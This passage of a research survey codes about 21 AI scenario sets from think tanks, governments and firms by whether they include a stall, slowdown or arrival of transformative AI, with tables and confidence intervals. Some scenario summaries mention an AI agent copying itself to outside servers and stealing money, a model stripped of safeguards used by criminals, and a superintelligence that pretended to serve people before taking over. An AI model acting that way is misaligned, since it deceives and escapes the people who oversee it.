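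In "A Bright Winter" the run disappoints. Share prices fall and start-ups close or turn to consulting, but the technology remains useful. Small models run on phones, free alternatives keep prices low, and doctors learn to check the advice they get from AI. Most people have time to adapt. Investors regain some confidence during 2028, but they fund practical products, and developers train no new large models that year. Strict stall is a better code for this scenario than slowdown because the levelling off comes early and lasts until the story ends. A strict coder could still choose slowdown, because AI improves for about a year before levelling off, which leaves the best AI in 2029 better than that of April 2025.

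In "Decentralised Mayhem", the run succeeds and ends the plateau. A rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download, a research collective removes its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. The Centre for Future Generations notes that these attacks and the slower development afterwards sharply limit further progress. Overall, AI improves more slowly than its earlier trend and never does most cognitive work, so this branch is an uneven slowdown.

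In **Big AI**, a few American companies dominate the market with capable agents that still need supervision. The website and PDF versions differ on how capable the agents are. On the website of the Centre for Future Generations, agents at the end of 2027 resemble interns who can manage projects lasting several hours but need frequent guidance. In the PDF, Özcan and colleagues describe agents that complete projects lasting several weeks by mid-2027 and do about 40% of all cognitive work in the American economy by 2029. Since companies are usually slow to adopt what AI can do, AI that already does 40% of the work could probably do more than half. The table follows the website, but a coder who used only the PDF could reasonably classify both endings as short, so citations of this scenario should specify the version.

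**Diplomacy.** AI becomes very capable in both endings, "Unstable Pause" and "Licensed Utopia". After an AI agent copies itself to outside servers and starts stealing money, governments agree to cooperate on safety. The United States and China later bar their companies from releasing more capable models to the public, but not from developing them. In "Unstable Pause", one company can run tens of thousands of AI researchers at about 50 times human speed by 2031, and only the agreement prevents it from deploying them widely. As with the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the pause changes who can use the technology more than when it arrives. In "Licensed Utopia", researchers solve the main safety problems, licensed companies release superhuman systems, and the world economy grows by 7% a year.

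"Arms Race" has two endings, which split over Taiwan in 2028, when analysts expect the United States to have superhuman AI before 2029. "Hot War" stops mid-conflict, after both sides have bombed data centres. It is best coded as no-arrival with war as the cause, because the fighting halts progress just before the expected breakthrough. It isn't a strict stall, since AI has improved enormously by then, and a coder could also argue that AI which writes most software and runs much of a war has already transformed the world. "Multipolar World" is easier to code as short, because the branch depends on what AI can do and both powers keep systems that could transform the economy if released.

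In **Take-off**, AI takes over its own development, and by late 2028 it could replace people in nearly every remote job. It ends in two short branches, one in which superintelligence keeps serving people and one in which it turns out to have been pretending to.

Under this coding, five endings are short branches and five are no-arrival branches. If Big AI and Hot War are read more generously, only the two Plateau endings lack transformative AI. Under either reading, one of the ten endings is a lasting stall. No ending is a medium or long branch, because the main stories run to 2032 at the latest, seven years after they were written. The epilogue runs to 2196 and could have included a late arrival, but it describes what superintelligence does after taking over.

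### How the think tank made its choice

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that might affect major decisions about AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI agents will reliably do ordinary office tasks, whether AI will speed up AI research at least threefold, and whether countries will sign a binding safety agreement. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these after comments from experts.

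Of the 512 combinations, 256 have no threefold speed-up of AI research. Two of the team's four listed rules for discarding combinations apply only to these slower futures. One rule removed those with an arms race between the United States and China, which leaves 128. The other removed those in which nobody knows how to keep very capable AI aligned with its developers, which leaves 64.

The second rule probably excluded little of value, because that problem matters less if AI never becomes very capable. The first rule excluded a scenario that governments might need to rehearse. The team argued that AI would probably not become a top security priority without an explosive speed-up in research. But governments act on what they expect, so two countries could spend heavily on a race before discovering that the technology had stalled. Planners would then have to deal with the arms race and the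 stalled technology at the same time.

The team also chose not to treat data shortages and a global recession as separate questions, because both matter mainly through their effect on AI research. This avoided counting the same thing twice, but it also combined different causes of a stall into one scenario, where data, training methods and funding all fail at about the same time. A planner can't use that scenario to compare a stall caused by a recession, which might end when the economy recovers, with one caused by a technical limit.

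The final set still includes slow futures, with Plateau and Big AI providing four of the ten endings. The Centre for Future Generations chose scenarios that were thought-provoking and diverse as well as plausible, so that policymakers could test their plans against a range of futures. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, asks experts how probable its three scenarios are.

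The think tank wrote that "there is no business-as-usual scenario" even if AI advances slowly, because wider use of existing AI would be enough to change work and culture. This is a reasonable conclusion from its Plateau stories, in which AI that has barely improved for two years still changes how doctors, accountants and programmers work.

### Worlds without dates

Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, and fellow computer scientist Boaz Barak published *Five Worlds of AI*, an informal scenario set, in April 2023. In the first world, "AI-Fizzle", progress in AI stalls fairly soon. AI still matters, but people come to see it much as they see nuclear power, as a technology that never fulfilled its early promise. AI changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did in the next two worlds, for the better in "Futurama" and for the worse in "AI-Dystopia". Superintelligence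 brings abundance in "Singularia" and destroys humanity in "Paperclipalypse".

AI-Fizzle is a no-arrival branch and probably a strict stall. The other four are arrivals without a date, so they can't be classified as short, medium or long. Aaronson and Barak borrowed their format from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds, each matching a possible answer to open questions about computation. A classification of that kind is supposed to cover the possible answers, even the dull ones, so it has to include a fizzle, which an author could leave out when describing only what they expect.

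*60+ Possible Futures*, a list posted on an AI safety forum, goes further and includes whole categories of futures without AGI. With more than 60 entries, the list has room for both a stall and a catastrophe. But a list of outcomes is much less useful for rehearsing a decision than a story with dates, companies and governments. The list does show that people in the safety community had thought of futures without AGI, and that leaving them out of longer works was a choice.

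### Is the charge fair?

The charge is fair to the AI Futures Project's main scenarios but not to safety writing as a whole. In 2025 the group depicted fast arrival because it expected something like it, and in 2026 it did so because it wanted to recommend a response. Lifland told AXRP that many people talked about an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked out in detail how one would happen, and that the team saw this as a gap to fill. These reasons justify writing such a story, but a government would need better ones to prepare for that story alone, and the group itself asked for alternatives.

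The two groups differ despite knowing each other's work. The Centre for Future Generations thanked 20 experts for comments, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, as well as Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the Canadian security scenarios. The think tank also used the computing projections from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own. Its scenarios still include a stall, even though some of its advisers expect fast progress, so the purpose of a set seems to influence its choice of branches more than its advisers' expectations do.

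This answer rests on a few works. Two sets from 2025 have not yet been coded: the four scenarios for 2030 from the Future of Life Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus, and the AGI futures from RAND. Including them could change the balance between fast and slow branches, but safety writers would still have published both.

Fast futures get far more detail than stalls. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, collected comments from more than 100 people and described much of 2027 month by month. "A Bright Winter" covers almost two years in a few hundred words, and AI-Fizzle has no calendar at all. A finance ministry could use *AI 2027* to work out what it would have to decide in a particular month, but to do the same for a stall it would have to write most of the calendar itself.

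## Which branches do economists, consultancies and companies include?

Most slow scenarios from business describe companies that get little out of AI, while the AI itself may keep improving. Of six sets published between 2024 and 2026, none contains a strict stall. Two include a slowdown, those from the World Economic Forum and the AI company Anthropic, though for Anthropic's set this is an inference. The slow scenarios in the other four sets, from Deloitte, EY, Shell and North American research libraries, are mainly about adoption, investment, regulation or trade.

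### A slowdown with "stalled" in its name

In January 2026, the World Economic Forum published its four futures for jobs in 2030. It wrote them for company strategists and built them from two variables: how fast AI gains ability and autonomy, and how many workers have the skills to use it.

| | Many workers are ready | Few workers are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
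| Incremental AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

AI therefore advances at the same pace in Stalled Progress as in Co-Pilot Economy, and the two scenarios differ only in the workforce. The World Economic Forum writes that in Stalled Progress AI "continues to improve", although breakthroughs are rare and costly. The stall is in economic growth and social progress. Its article summarising the set, *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs*, likewise describes Stalled Progress as gradual AI progress combined with a workforce that lacks critical skills.

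Slowdown is the best code for both incremental scenarios, because incremental progress would fall well short of METR's trend in task length. The Forum also lists "slower AI progress" among the opportunities in Stalled Progress, because it gives governments time to agree on standards. The Forum calls progress "steady" in both scenarios. This probably means slower than the trend, since the Forum's other setting is exponential progress, though it could mean that the trend continues.

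Stalled Progress results from a combination of rising computing costs, the limits of existing models, a shortage of skilled staff, and regulators who become cautious after the share prices of AI companies fall. Businesses automate routine work mainly to fill vacancies. Entry-level jobs become harder to find, and many displaced workers move into gig work or services, while skilled trades gain value. An employer could use the scenario to plan for a badly trained workforce, but not for AI that changes little between 2026 and 2030.

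Investors also lose money in Co-Pilot Economy, where the "AI bubble" bursts in the mid-2020s and funding for the most advanced AI ventures dries up. Yet AI keeps improving, governments and companies invest in training, and labour productivity grows faster than the 1.5% a year of the early 2020s. A similar fall in the market leads to frustration in the other scenario but moderate prosperity in this one, and the Forum attributes the difference to skills.

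Both exponential scenarios are short branches. In Supercharged Progress, AGI is much closer but has not arrived. Even so, global growth approaches 10% a year and some workers each oversee hundreds of "digital employees". In The Age of Displacement, technology performs more than half of all work tasks, and close to 90% in the most exposed industries. Those shares include older kinds of machine as well as AI. Still, changes of that size within four years would probably match the Industrial Revolution. As in the UK's 2026 set, no scenario has AI progress continuing on trend but falling short of the threshold.

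The Forum's table of indicators measures AI ability by the average score of the top five models on MMMU, a test of college-level questions that combine text and images. This is a poor measure. The average was already 84.2 out of 100, so the score had too little room to rise to show much difference between exponential and incremental progress by 2030.

The Forum's advice is also weaker because none of its four scenarios includes a stall in AI progress. The Forum recommends nine "no-regret" strategies meant to help in any scenario, and one is to invest in workflows built around AI agents. This is sensible in all four scenarios because agents improve in each, but a company might well regret the investment if agents stayed as unreliable as they were when it bought them.

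### Anthropic's three sizes of economic effect

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled the American economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute. They called their three scenarios modest, substantial and extreme change, and assigned them no probabilities. Korinek also wrote the three scenarios of 2023.

The model divides the spread of AI into three quantities: the share of work tasks that AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much that use raises productivity.

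| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, as a share of all tasks | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks done with AI, as a share of all tasks | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on tasks done with AI | 35% | 57% | About 120% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
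| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows by the productivity gain (as a natural logarithm: 0.30, 0.45 or 0.80) and by labour's 60% share of income approximates the full model's rise in overall productivity. For the modest scenario, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.6 gives 0.7%, the same as the full model. For the other scenarios, the calculation gives 3.2% and 14.4%, against 3.1% and 13.4% in the full model. GDP rises by more than productivity because companies respond by investing in more equipment, above all computing power.

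Korinek and colleagues chose the scenarios to span published estimates. The modest effect is slightly larger than an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and similar to figures from the OECD. The substantial effect corresponds to 2023 forecasts from banks and consultancies, including McKinsey, and to later work by Aghion and Bunel and by the Penn Wharton Budget Model. For the extreme effect, they cite writing on AGI and rapid growth, such as Davidson's 2023 model of an AI take-off, *AI 2027* and Korinek's own earlier scenarios.

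The extreme scenario is much milder than some of the published work it represents. AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 in this scenario, while machines could do all human work by then in Korinek's aggressive scenario from 2023. The model also leaves out robotics and some of the ways AI research could speed itself up, so it can't produce the explosive growth described in the most dramatic accounts.

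Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62.4% of American workers, and in the model that share is the upper limit of what AI can affect. Dividing each scenario's share of affected tasks by this limit gives the share of cognitive work AI could affect, which is 32% in the modest scenario, 48% in the substantial one and 80% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario is therefore a short branch. The substantial scenario is a borderline no-arrival branch, because AI would reach half of cognitive work if it could affect 31.2% of all tasks instead of 30%.

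The modest scenario is a no-arrival branch and probably a slowdown. The share of tasks that AI can affect rises from 14% in mid-2026 to 20% in 2030, but the productivity gain on each task stays at 35%, a figure based on field trials and leading firms. The gain estimated from people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is roughly fivefold, and actual gains in this scenario never move towards that figure.

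Even this modest rise in reach may not require better AI. The starting figure of 14% is based on the tasks for which people already use Claude, while the figures for 2030 are based on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues (2024) of which tasks AI could feasibly help with. People could start using existing models for more of those tasks, so the modest scenario is compatible with a strict stall. But Korinek and colleagues don't describe one, and they attribute the small effect partly to modest capabilities and partly to slow adoption.

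The model can't separate these causes, because it uses only the product of reach and use. If AI's reach stayed at 14% of tasks but people used it for 29% of those tasks, AI would again be involved in 4% of all work, with the same effect on productivity. If AI could do all cognitive work but people still used it for only 10% of what it could do, as in mid-2026, it would be involved in about 6% of all work. Transformative AI would have arrived, but if the gain per task were unchanged, the economy would still look much more like the modest scenario than the extreme one.

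Economic data won't soon show which scenario is under way, because almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the muted effects on employment so far are consistent with both a future in which AI remains a small technology and the early part of an extreme scenario.

The team also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected of AI and ran the median answers through the model. The economic result was close to the substantial scenario. But the median answer on ability was that AI would be able to do 44% of all tasks by 2030, or about 70% of cognitive work. That would mean AI arrives within four years, although the effect on GDP falls well short of the extreme scenario. Roughly 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time at all on tasks suited to it. No scenario represents this view, which is more pessimistic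 than the lowest one, though field trials suggest it is wrong.

### Why slow adoption is not a slowdown branch

Branch codes depend on what the best AI can do, so slow adoption, a loss of investment or new rules don't by themselves make a scenario a slowdown. After a market crash, for example, existing models would remain, and developers with enough cash could train new ones. A shortage of money that lasted for years could slow research too, but the scenario would have to include that effect to count as a slowdown.

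The difference between slow adoption and stalled technology matters to anyone using the scenarios. If good technology is being adopted slowly, a competitor can catch up or pull ahead as soon as it decides to use what already exists. But waiting for the next model won't fix a company's problems if the technology has stopped improving.

The Association of Research Libraries and the Coalition for Networked Information consulted more than 300 of their members for *The ARL/CNI 2035 Scenarios* (2024). The scenarios vary in how much foresight goes into the design of AI and how well society adapts to it. In "Technocratic AI", the technology is impressive but has little effect on research by 2035, because the public is wary of important uses and technology companies prefer consumer products that make money easily. People can hold conversations with recreated ancestors and historical figures, and the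 director of a research foundation feels, or thinks she feels, Charles Darwin shake her hand. This is a no-arrival branch with slow adoption in one field, and nothing in it suggests that AI has fallen below its trend.

In "Divisive AI", by contrast, organisations adopt AI too quickly. Biased systems harm people, the public loses trust, and governments respond with a patchwork of rules. AI mostly gives advice that people follow too readily, so this is another no-arrival branch. These problems come from careless design and bad data, much as in Canada's "Algorithms in the shadows", so the scenario doesn't imply a slowdown.

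ARL and CNI wanted their set to cover everything from the failure of AI applications to AGI, but it includes neither a technical failure nor AGI. Even in "Autonomous AI", the most advanced scenario, AGI has not arrived. AI does research alongside people and manages some of them, and the foundation has made its AI assistant a codirector. That is probably transformative AI. By 2035 the assistant has held the post for a couple of years, so transformative AI arrives about nine years after the scenario was written, which makes the branch short. If AI crossed the threshold only in 2035, the branch would be medium. The remaining scenario, "Democratizing AI", focuses on people whose abilities AI enhances, and it is unclear how much cognitive work the technology could do alone.

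### Regulation in EY's "Constraint"

EY's *Unlocking Possibilities* presents four futures for 2030: Growth, Transform, Constraint and Collapse. EY had developed them by spring 2025, when a survey used them.

Constraint is the slow one. Trading systems malfunction, medical AI misdiagnoses patients, and errors persist in financial reports written with AI. Companies face new legal claims and reconsider how they use the technology. It is harder to tell whether AI itself improves more slowly, because EY and its partners have described the scenario in different ways:

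- In EY's *Four futures of AI*, regulation and worries about trust slow adoption.
- In EY's *Will government shape AI’s future — or will AI shape government?*, a 2026 version for American officials, AI continues "on a shorter leash", and safety comes first even if innovation slows as well as adoption.
- In The Information's *Four AI futures for enterprise tech* (2025), an article by a technology news outlet using EY's framework, one definition has regulation setting the pace of AI progress. The question that the outlet put to its readers was about companies slowing their adoption.

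A law requiring hospitals to test AI before using it would slow adoption, while a law limiting the size of training runs could slow progress in the technology. Nearly all of EY's examples are errors in the use of AI, followed by legal liability and demands for proof, so Constraint is better read as a scenario about adoption and regulation. It is a no-arrival branch but not clearly a slowdown.

Growth is also a no-arrival branch. AI improves in small steps along its current path, and specialised agents take over much of the routine work in finance, human resources and legal departments. Transform is a short branch because EY identifies it with AGI, although in the version for officials, systems are only "approaching" general-purpose reasoning.

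EY's Collapse scenario begins with a major breakthrough that gives a single company control of the most advanced AI. The collapse is in competition rather than in the technology, which does very well. EY doesn't describe the breakthrough in enough detail to show whether AI could do most cognitive work, so the scenario's branch is unclear.

The Information asked 261 of its readers about the four futures in March and April 2025. Of these readers, 72% thought Growth likely over the following 12 months, 40% thought Transform likely, and only 15% thought Constraint likely. With Collapse included, the answers add up to more than 100%, so many readers thought several futures could happen together. Only 28% considered their companies prepared for Constraint, compared with 63% for Growth. The readers were self-selected and many worked in technology or media, but planners have good reason to rehearse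 a scenario that few people expect or have prepared for.

### Deloitte's crash with a technical cause

Deloitte's *Four futures of generative AI in the enterprise* clearly mixes adoption and capability problems. It looks ahead to the end of 2027 and is dated here to 2024, because its most recent sources are from September of that year. Its scenarios differ in whether companies meet their performance targets with generative AI and whether the benefits are shared widely.

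In "The bubble bursts", AI-made text, pictures and video keep looking better, but the systems still make factual errors. Managers receive more and more analysis that looks professional but contains subtle mistakes. Companies that laid off staff expecting savings don't get them. Returns disappoint, and the technology industry and the wider market decline. Businesses that moved cautiously do better, and some find uses where AI reliably helps.

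The underlying problem in this scenario is technical. More staff training or better management would reduce the damage but wouldn't stop the models from making things up. Deloitte also raises the possibility that training on AI-written data could make models worse over time. However, one part of AI's performance improves rapidly, and the main disappointment is that results fall short of expectations. The best code is no-arrival, but the scenario borders on slowdown, and a coder who considered accuracy the most important ability could reasonably choose slowdown instead.

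Most of Deloitte's evidence for the scenario concerns adoption. More than a third of surveyed executives named a lack of confidence in results among their top three risks, and only 35% of respondents tracked the return on their investment to show its value. Deloitte also notes that virtual reality and autonomous cars took longer to commercialise than expected. These facts make a disappointing market plausible, but they give little indication of whether developers would have fixed the accuracy problem by 2027.

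In Deloitte's other difficult scenario, "Advancement depends on humans", technology changes quickly, but companies struggle to use AI beyond small trials and laws lag behind. Workers produce more presentations and send avatars to meetings, partly to look busy, which leaves managers with more material to check. In "Growth with costs", technical advances continue, early adopters gain a lasting advantage and unemployment rises. In "All systems go", companies combine AI with human skills and grow without large job losses. All three are no-arrival branches without a slowdown, because AI keeps advancing but people are still essential to much office work.

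Deloitte says in its introduction that AI advances could slow and mentions forecasts of AGI by the end of the decade, but it gives neither possibility its own scenario. The 2027 horizon helps explain why there is no AGI scenario. It doesn't explain why there is no slowdown scenario, since a slowdown could have begun immediately.

### Shell's view to 2050

Energy companies have to plan further ahead because power stations and pipelines last for decades. Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) notes that new energy technologies have usually taken 15 to 25 years to become established and another 15 to 25 to spread through the whole system. Shell's economic figures run to 2050, so they could include transformative AI arriving in 2040, for example.

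Shell's set has three scenarios. In "Surge", AI raises productivity and starts a new wave of economic growth. In "Archipelagos", worries about resources, borders and trade hold back the development of technology. For "Horizon", Shell started from the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 and worked out what the world would have to do to reach it, so it chose that scenario for its climate result rather than its rate of AI progress.

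Wood's (2025) slide presentation of the set, *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, adds an approximate date: in Surge, quantum computing boosts AI in the 2030s and leads to a "new technocratic era". If that meant transformative AI, it would arrive 5 to 14 years after writing, so the branch could be short or medium. But the slides measure AI's effect by output per worker and the number of workers it displaces, and don't describe what the AI can do.

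Archipelagos is just as hard to code, because Shell attributes its slower technology to insecurity and trade friction, which could affect AI in two ways. SAFETY4SEA's *Shell unveils 2025 energy security scenarios*, an article in the shipping press, describes countries that put their own interests ahead of cooperating to spread the use of AI. Trade restrictions could delay chips for training better models, or they could keep existing models out of some countries. Both would reduce growth and electricity demand, the effects Shell wanted to explore, but only the delay in training would slow the best AI. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) keeps the same three scenarios, so the two editions should count as one set.

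### The codes compared

| Set | Written | Horizon | Slowdown | Other no-arrival | Short | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 2026 (publication date) | 2030 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2026 | 2030 | 1 (inferred) | 1 (borderline) | 1 | 0 |
| Deloitte | 2024 (inferred) | 2027 | 0 | 4 (one borderline) | 0 | 0 |
| EY | 2025 (inferred) | 2030 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
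| Shell | 2025 | 2050 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| ARL and CNI | 2024 | 2035 | 0 | 2 | 1 (inferred) | 1 |

No set has a clear medium branch. The sets that end in 2027 or 2030 are too short to include one, and Shell's covers 25 years but gives no arrival date.

The emphasis on adoption suits many of the intended readers. A library director or a head of human resources can't change how fast AI improves, but can decide where to use it and how to train staff. Deloitte and EY also sell advice on those decisions, which may draw them towards problems that better management could solve. The scenarios are less useful to a bank lending money for a data centre. The bank can use them to test what happens if customers are slow to buy, but none of them covers a case in which developers spend the money and the next models are barely better.

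## How often is a stall or a future without transformative AI left out?

Of 21 AI scenario sets written between 2016 and 2026, 16 (76%) contain no strict stall, in which the best AI systems soon stop improving much. Only three of 20 sets (15%) leave out futures without transformative AI, and the remaining set is too vague about AI to judge. The two rates differ so much because most sets include a future without transformative AI simply by ending early, while AI is still improving.

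### The 21 sets

In the table, a question mark means that a set gives too little detail to tell whether it includes the branch. A dash means that the set ends too early to include it.

| Set | Author type | Written | Horizon | Scenarios | Short | Medium | Long | Slowdown | Strict stall | Any no-arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Millennium Project | Other | 2016 | 2050 | 3 | ? | Yes | ? | No | No | No |
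| PwC | Business | 2017 | 2030 | 4 | No | No | – | No | No | Yes |
| Makridakis | Other | 2017 | 2037 | 4 | No | Yes | – | No | No | Yes |
| World Economic Forum | Business | 2018 | 2030 | 8 | ? | ? | – | No | No | Yes |
| Dellot and colleagues | Other | 2019 | 2035 | 4 | ? | ? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government Office for Science | Official | 2023 | 2030 | 5 | Yes | – | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aaronson and Barak | AI safety | 2023 | None | 5 | ? | ? | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
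| Korinek | Business | 2023 | 2043 | 3 | Yes | Yes | – | No | No | Yes |
| ARL and CNI | Other | 2024 | 2035 | 4 | Yes | ? | – | No | No | Yes |
| Deloitte | Business | 2024 | 2027 | 4 | No | – | – | No | No | Yes |
| OECD | Official | 2025 | 2030 | 4 | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Official | 2025 | 2030 | 5 | Yes | – | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Barhoumi and colleagues | Official | 2025 | About 2030 | 2 | Yes | – | – | No | No | No |
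| *AI 2027* | AI safety | 2025 | About 2030 | 2 | Yes | – | – | No | No | No |
| Centre for Future Generations | AI safety | 2025 | 2032 | 10 | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EY | Business | 2025 | 2030 | 4 | Yes | – | – | No | No | Yes |
| Shell | Business | 2025 | 2050 | 3 | ? | ? | – | ? | No | ? |
| Government Office for Science | Official | 2026 | 2030 | 5 | Yes | – | – | Yes | No | Yes |
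| Policy Horizons Canada | Official | 2026 | 2035 | 4 | ? | – | – | No | No | Yes |
| World Economic Forum | Business | 2026 | 2030 | 4 | Yes | – | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Korinek and colleagues | Business | 2026 | 2030 | 3 | Yes | – | – | Yes | No | Yes |

"Official" covers governments and international bodies, and "AI safety" covers safety researchers and AI think tanks. "Business" includes economists, consultancies and companies. "Other" is made up of a charity, a general think tank, an academic forecaster and two library associations.

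Some works from earlier sections have no row of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the OECD's scenarios, Korinek's 2024 lecture repeats his 2023 set, and Shell's 2026 edition reuses its 2025 scenarios. The International Energy Agency's cases are versions of a forecast, and *60+ Possible Futures* is a list of outcomes. The UK health department adapted three existing scenarios.

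### The two omission rates

The sets from The Millennium Project, Barhoumi and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project (*AI 2027*) have no branch in which transformative AI doesn't arrive. The share of sets without such a branch excludes Shell's, because its scenarios don't show whether transformative AI arrives. Including Shell would make the share 3 of 21 (14%) if its set has such a branch and 4 of 21 (19%) if it doesn't.

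Shell is counted among the 16 of 21 scenario sets (76%) that leave out a strict stall, which requires some description of AI that stops improving. None of Shell's scenarios has one. Excluding Shell would barely change the result, to 15 of 20 (75%).

Counting individual scenarios makes stalls look even rarer. The 21 sets contain 90 scenarios, counting each of the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings as a separate scenario.

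| Branch | Scenarios | Share of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 24 | 27% |
| Medium | 4 | 4% |
| Long | 0 | 0% |
| Strict stall | 5 | 6% |
| Slowdown | 9 | 10% |
| Other no-arrival | 32 | 36% |
| Arrival date or branch unclear | 16 | 18% |

Transformative AI does not arrive in just over half of the scenarios (46 of 90), but in 32 of those 46, AI neither stalls nor clearly slows down. Many of these 32 describe working life in 2030 or 2035, with AI still improving and people still doing most of the thinking. A planner can learn from them how companies might use AI, but not what happens if AI stops improving.

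Twelve of the 21 sets (57%), a share between the two main rates, include neither a clear slowdown nor a strict stall. An organisation that relied only on one of these sets would never practise for AI progress falling below trend.

The 6% share for strict stalls is low partly because no set contains more than one. Even in the five sets that include a stall, stalls make up only 5 of 28 scenarios (18%). Including only one is reasonable, since three would leave little room for other scenarios. The omission rate better indicates whether a reader will see a stall at all.

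No set has a clear long branch, but this is weak evidence of what authors think about late arrivals, because only The Millennium Project's set has a horizon long enough to include one. Two of that set's three arrivals have no clear year. Shell's horizon is one year too short. Nine sets could have included a medium branch, counting the undated set from Aaronson and Barak. Three clearly do, PwC's clearly doesn't, and the other five might.

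### How uncertain the rates are

With only 21 sets, a few more or fewer stalls would change the rate noticeably. A confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, assuming the sets are a random sample from a larger population. The usual formula works badly for small samples. For 3 of 20, it gives −1% to 31%, although a rate can't be negative.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend either it or the Jeffreys interval for small samples. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, explains that the Wilson interval comes from working backwards from a hypothesis test. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest true rate that would make the observed share unsurprising.

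Let *p* be the observed share, *n* the number of sets and *z* the value 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence. A true rate *r* is compatible with the data if *p* lies within *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) of it. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *r*, whose two solutions are the limits of the interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For strict stalls, *p* is 16/21, or 0.762, and *z*² is 3.84.

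1. The centre is (0.762 + 3.84/42) / (1 + 3.84/21) = 0.853/1.183 = 0.721.
2. The distance from the centre to each limit is 1.96 × √(0.762 × 0.238/21 + 3.84/1,764) / 1.183 = 0.172.
3. The interval therefore runs from 0.549 to 0.894, or about 55% to 89%.

The same steps give 5% to 36% for sets without a no-arrival branch, and 37% to 76% for sets with neither a slowdown nor a strict stall. The exact method NIST describes for small samples gives a slightly wider range for sets without a strict stall, 53% to 92%. Under either method, more than half of the sets in the larger population would lack a strict stall.

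A smaller table would not have settled that question. If six of nine sets lacked a strict stall, the interval would be about 35% to 88%, and if one of nine lacked a no-arrival branch, it would be 2% to 44%.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in a small random sample, but these 21 sets are not a random sample. They came from searches, which are more likely to find sets that are famous, in English or free to read. Searches can easily miss scenarios that a consultancy writes for paying clients. For example, *4 Future AI Scenarios* is a session from the research and advisory company Gartner about whether the next phase of AI will be superintelligent, superpowerful, "superdisappointing" or a "superdisaster". Its abstract mentions the possibility of another AI winter. The disappointing future could be either a strict stall or a story about poor returns like Deloitte's, so the set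 has no code.

Other known sets are also missing, including the Forecasting Research Institute's three scenarios, the four that the Future of Life Institute wrote with Metaculus, and RAND's futures for AGI. It would take 12 more sets with a strict stall to bring the omission rate below half, but four would lower it from 76% to 64%.

The formula also assumes that the sets are independent, which they are not. The Centre for Future Generations drew on Shell's 2025 scenarios for its own and used the UK's 2023 set to support its method of combining uncertainties. Its researchers also met regularly with other scenario writers in the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group founded by the research organisation Convergence Analysis. Sets that influence one another carry less information than the same number of independent sets, so the interval understates the uncertainty. The problem is worse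 for the share of individual scenarios, because authors choose the scenarios in a set to differ from one another.

### Who leaves a stall out?

| Author type | Sets | No no-arrival branch | No strict stall | 95% interval for no strict stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 6 | 1 | 4 | 30% to 90% |
| AI safety | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6% to 79% |
| Business | 8 | 0 of 7 | 8 | 68% to 100% |
| Other | 4 | 1 | 3 | 30% to 95% |

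Business is the only group with a fairly clear result, since all eight of its sets leave out a strict stall. The usual formula would give an interval of exactly 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that eight sets leave no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models with small samples, explains that the Wilson interval avoids this because it isn't centred on the observed share. Here its centre is 84%.

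The result for business could still be a coincidence. If the five stalls were distributed at random among the 21 sets, the chance that none would be in the eight business sets would be about 6% (1,287 of 20,349 possible arrangements). That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the idea for the test came from the pattern in the table. However, a plausible reason for the pattern is that most slow scenarios from business are about how companies use AI.

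Two of the three safety sets contain a strict stall, the highest share of any group. This counts against the idea that safety researchers are unusually likely to leave stalls out, but three sets are too few to show that they are unusually likely to include them. Recoding one set would change the group's omission rate by 33 percentage points.

### Recoding the doubtful cases

Three of the five strict stalls depend on a judgement that another reader might not share.

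In Aaronson and Barak's AI-Fizzle scenario, progress stops "fairly soon," with no dates and no description of the last systems. Dellot and colleagues' Precision Economy includes a recap in which technology advances steadily.

The third is A Bright Winter, one of two endings to the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario. The think tank's method notes include a rough projection of how far AI can automate AI research, in which progress stalls only in 2028. That is about three years after the scenario was written, which is late for a strict stall, so the ending could reasonably be coded as a slowdown instead.

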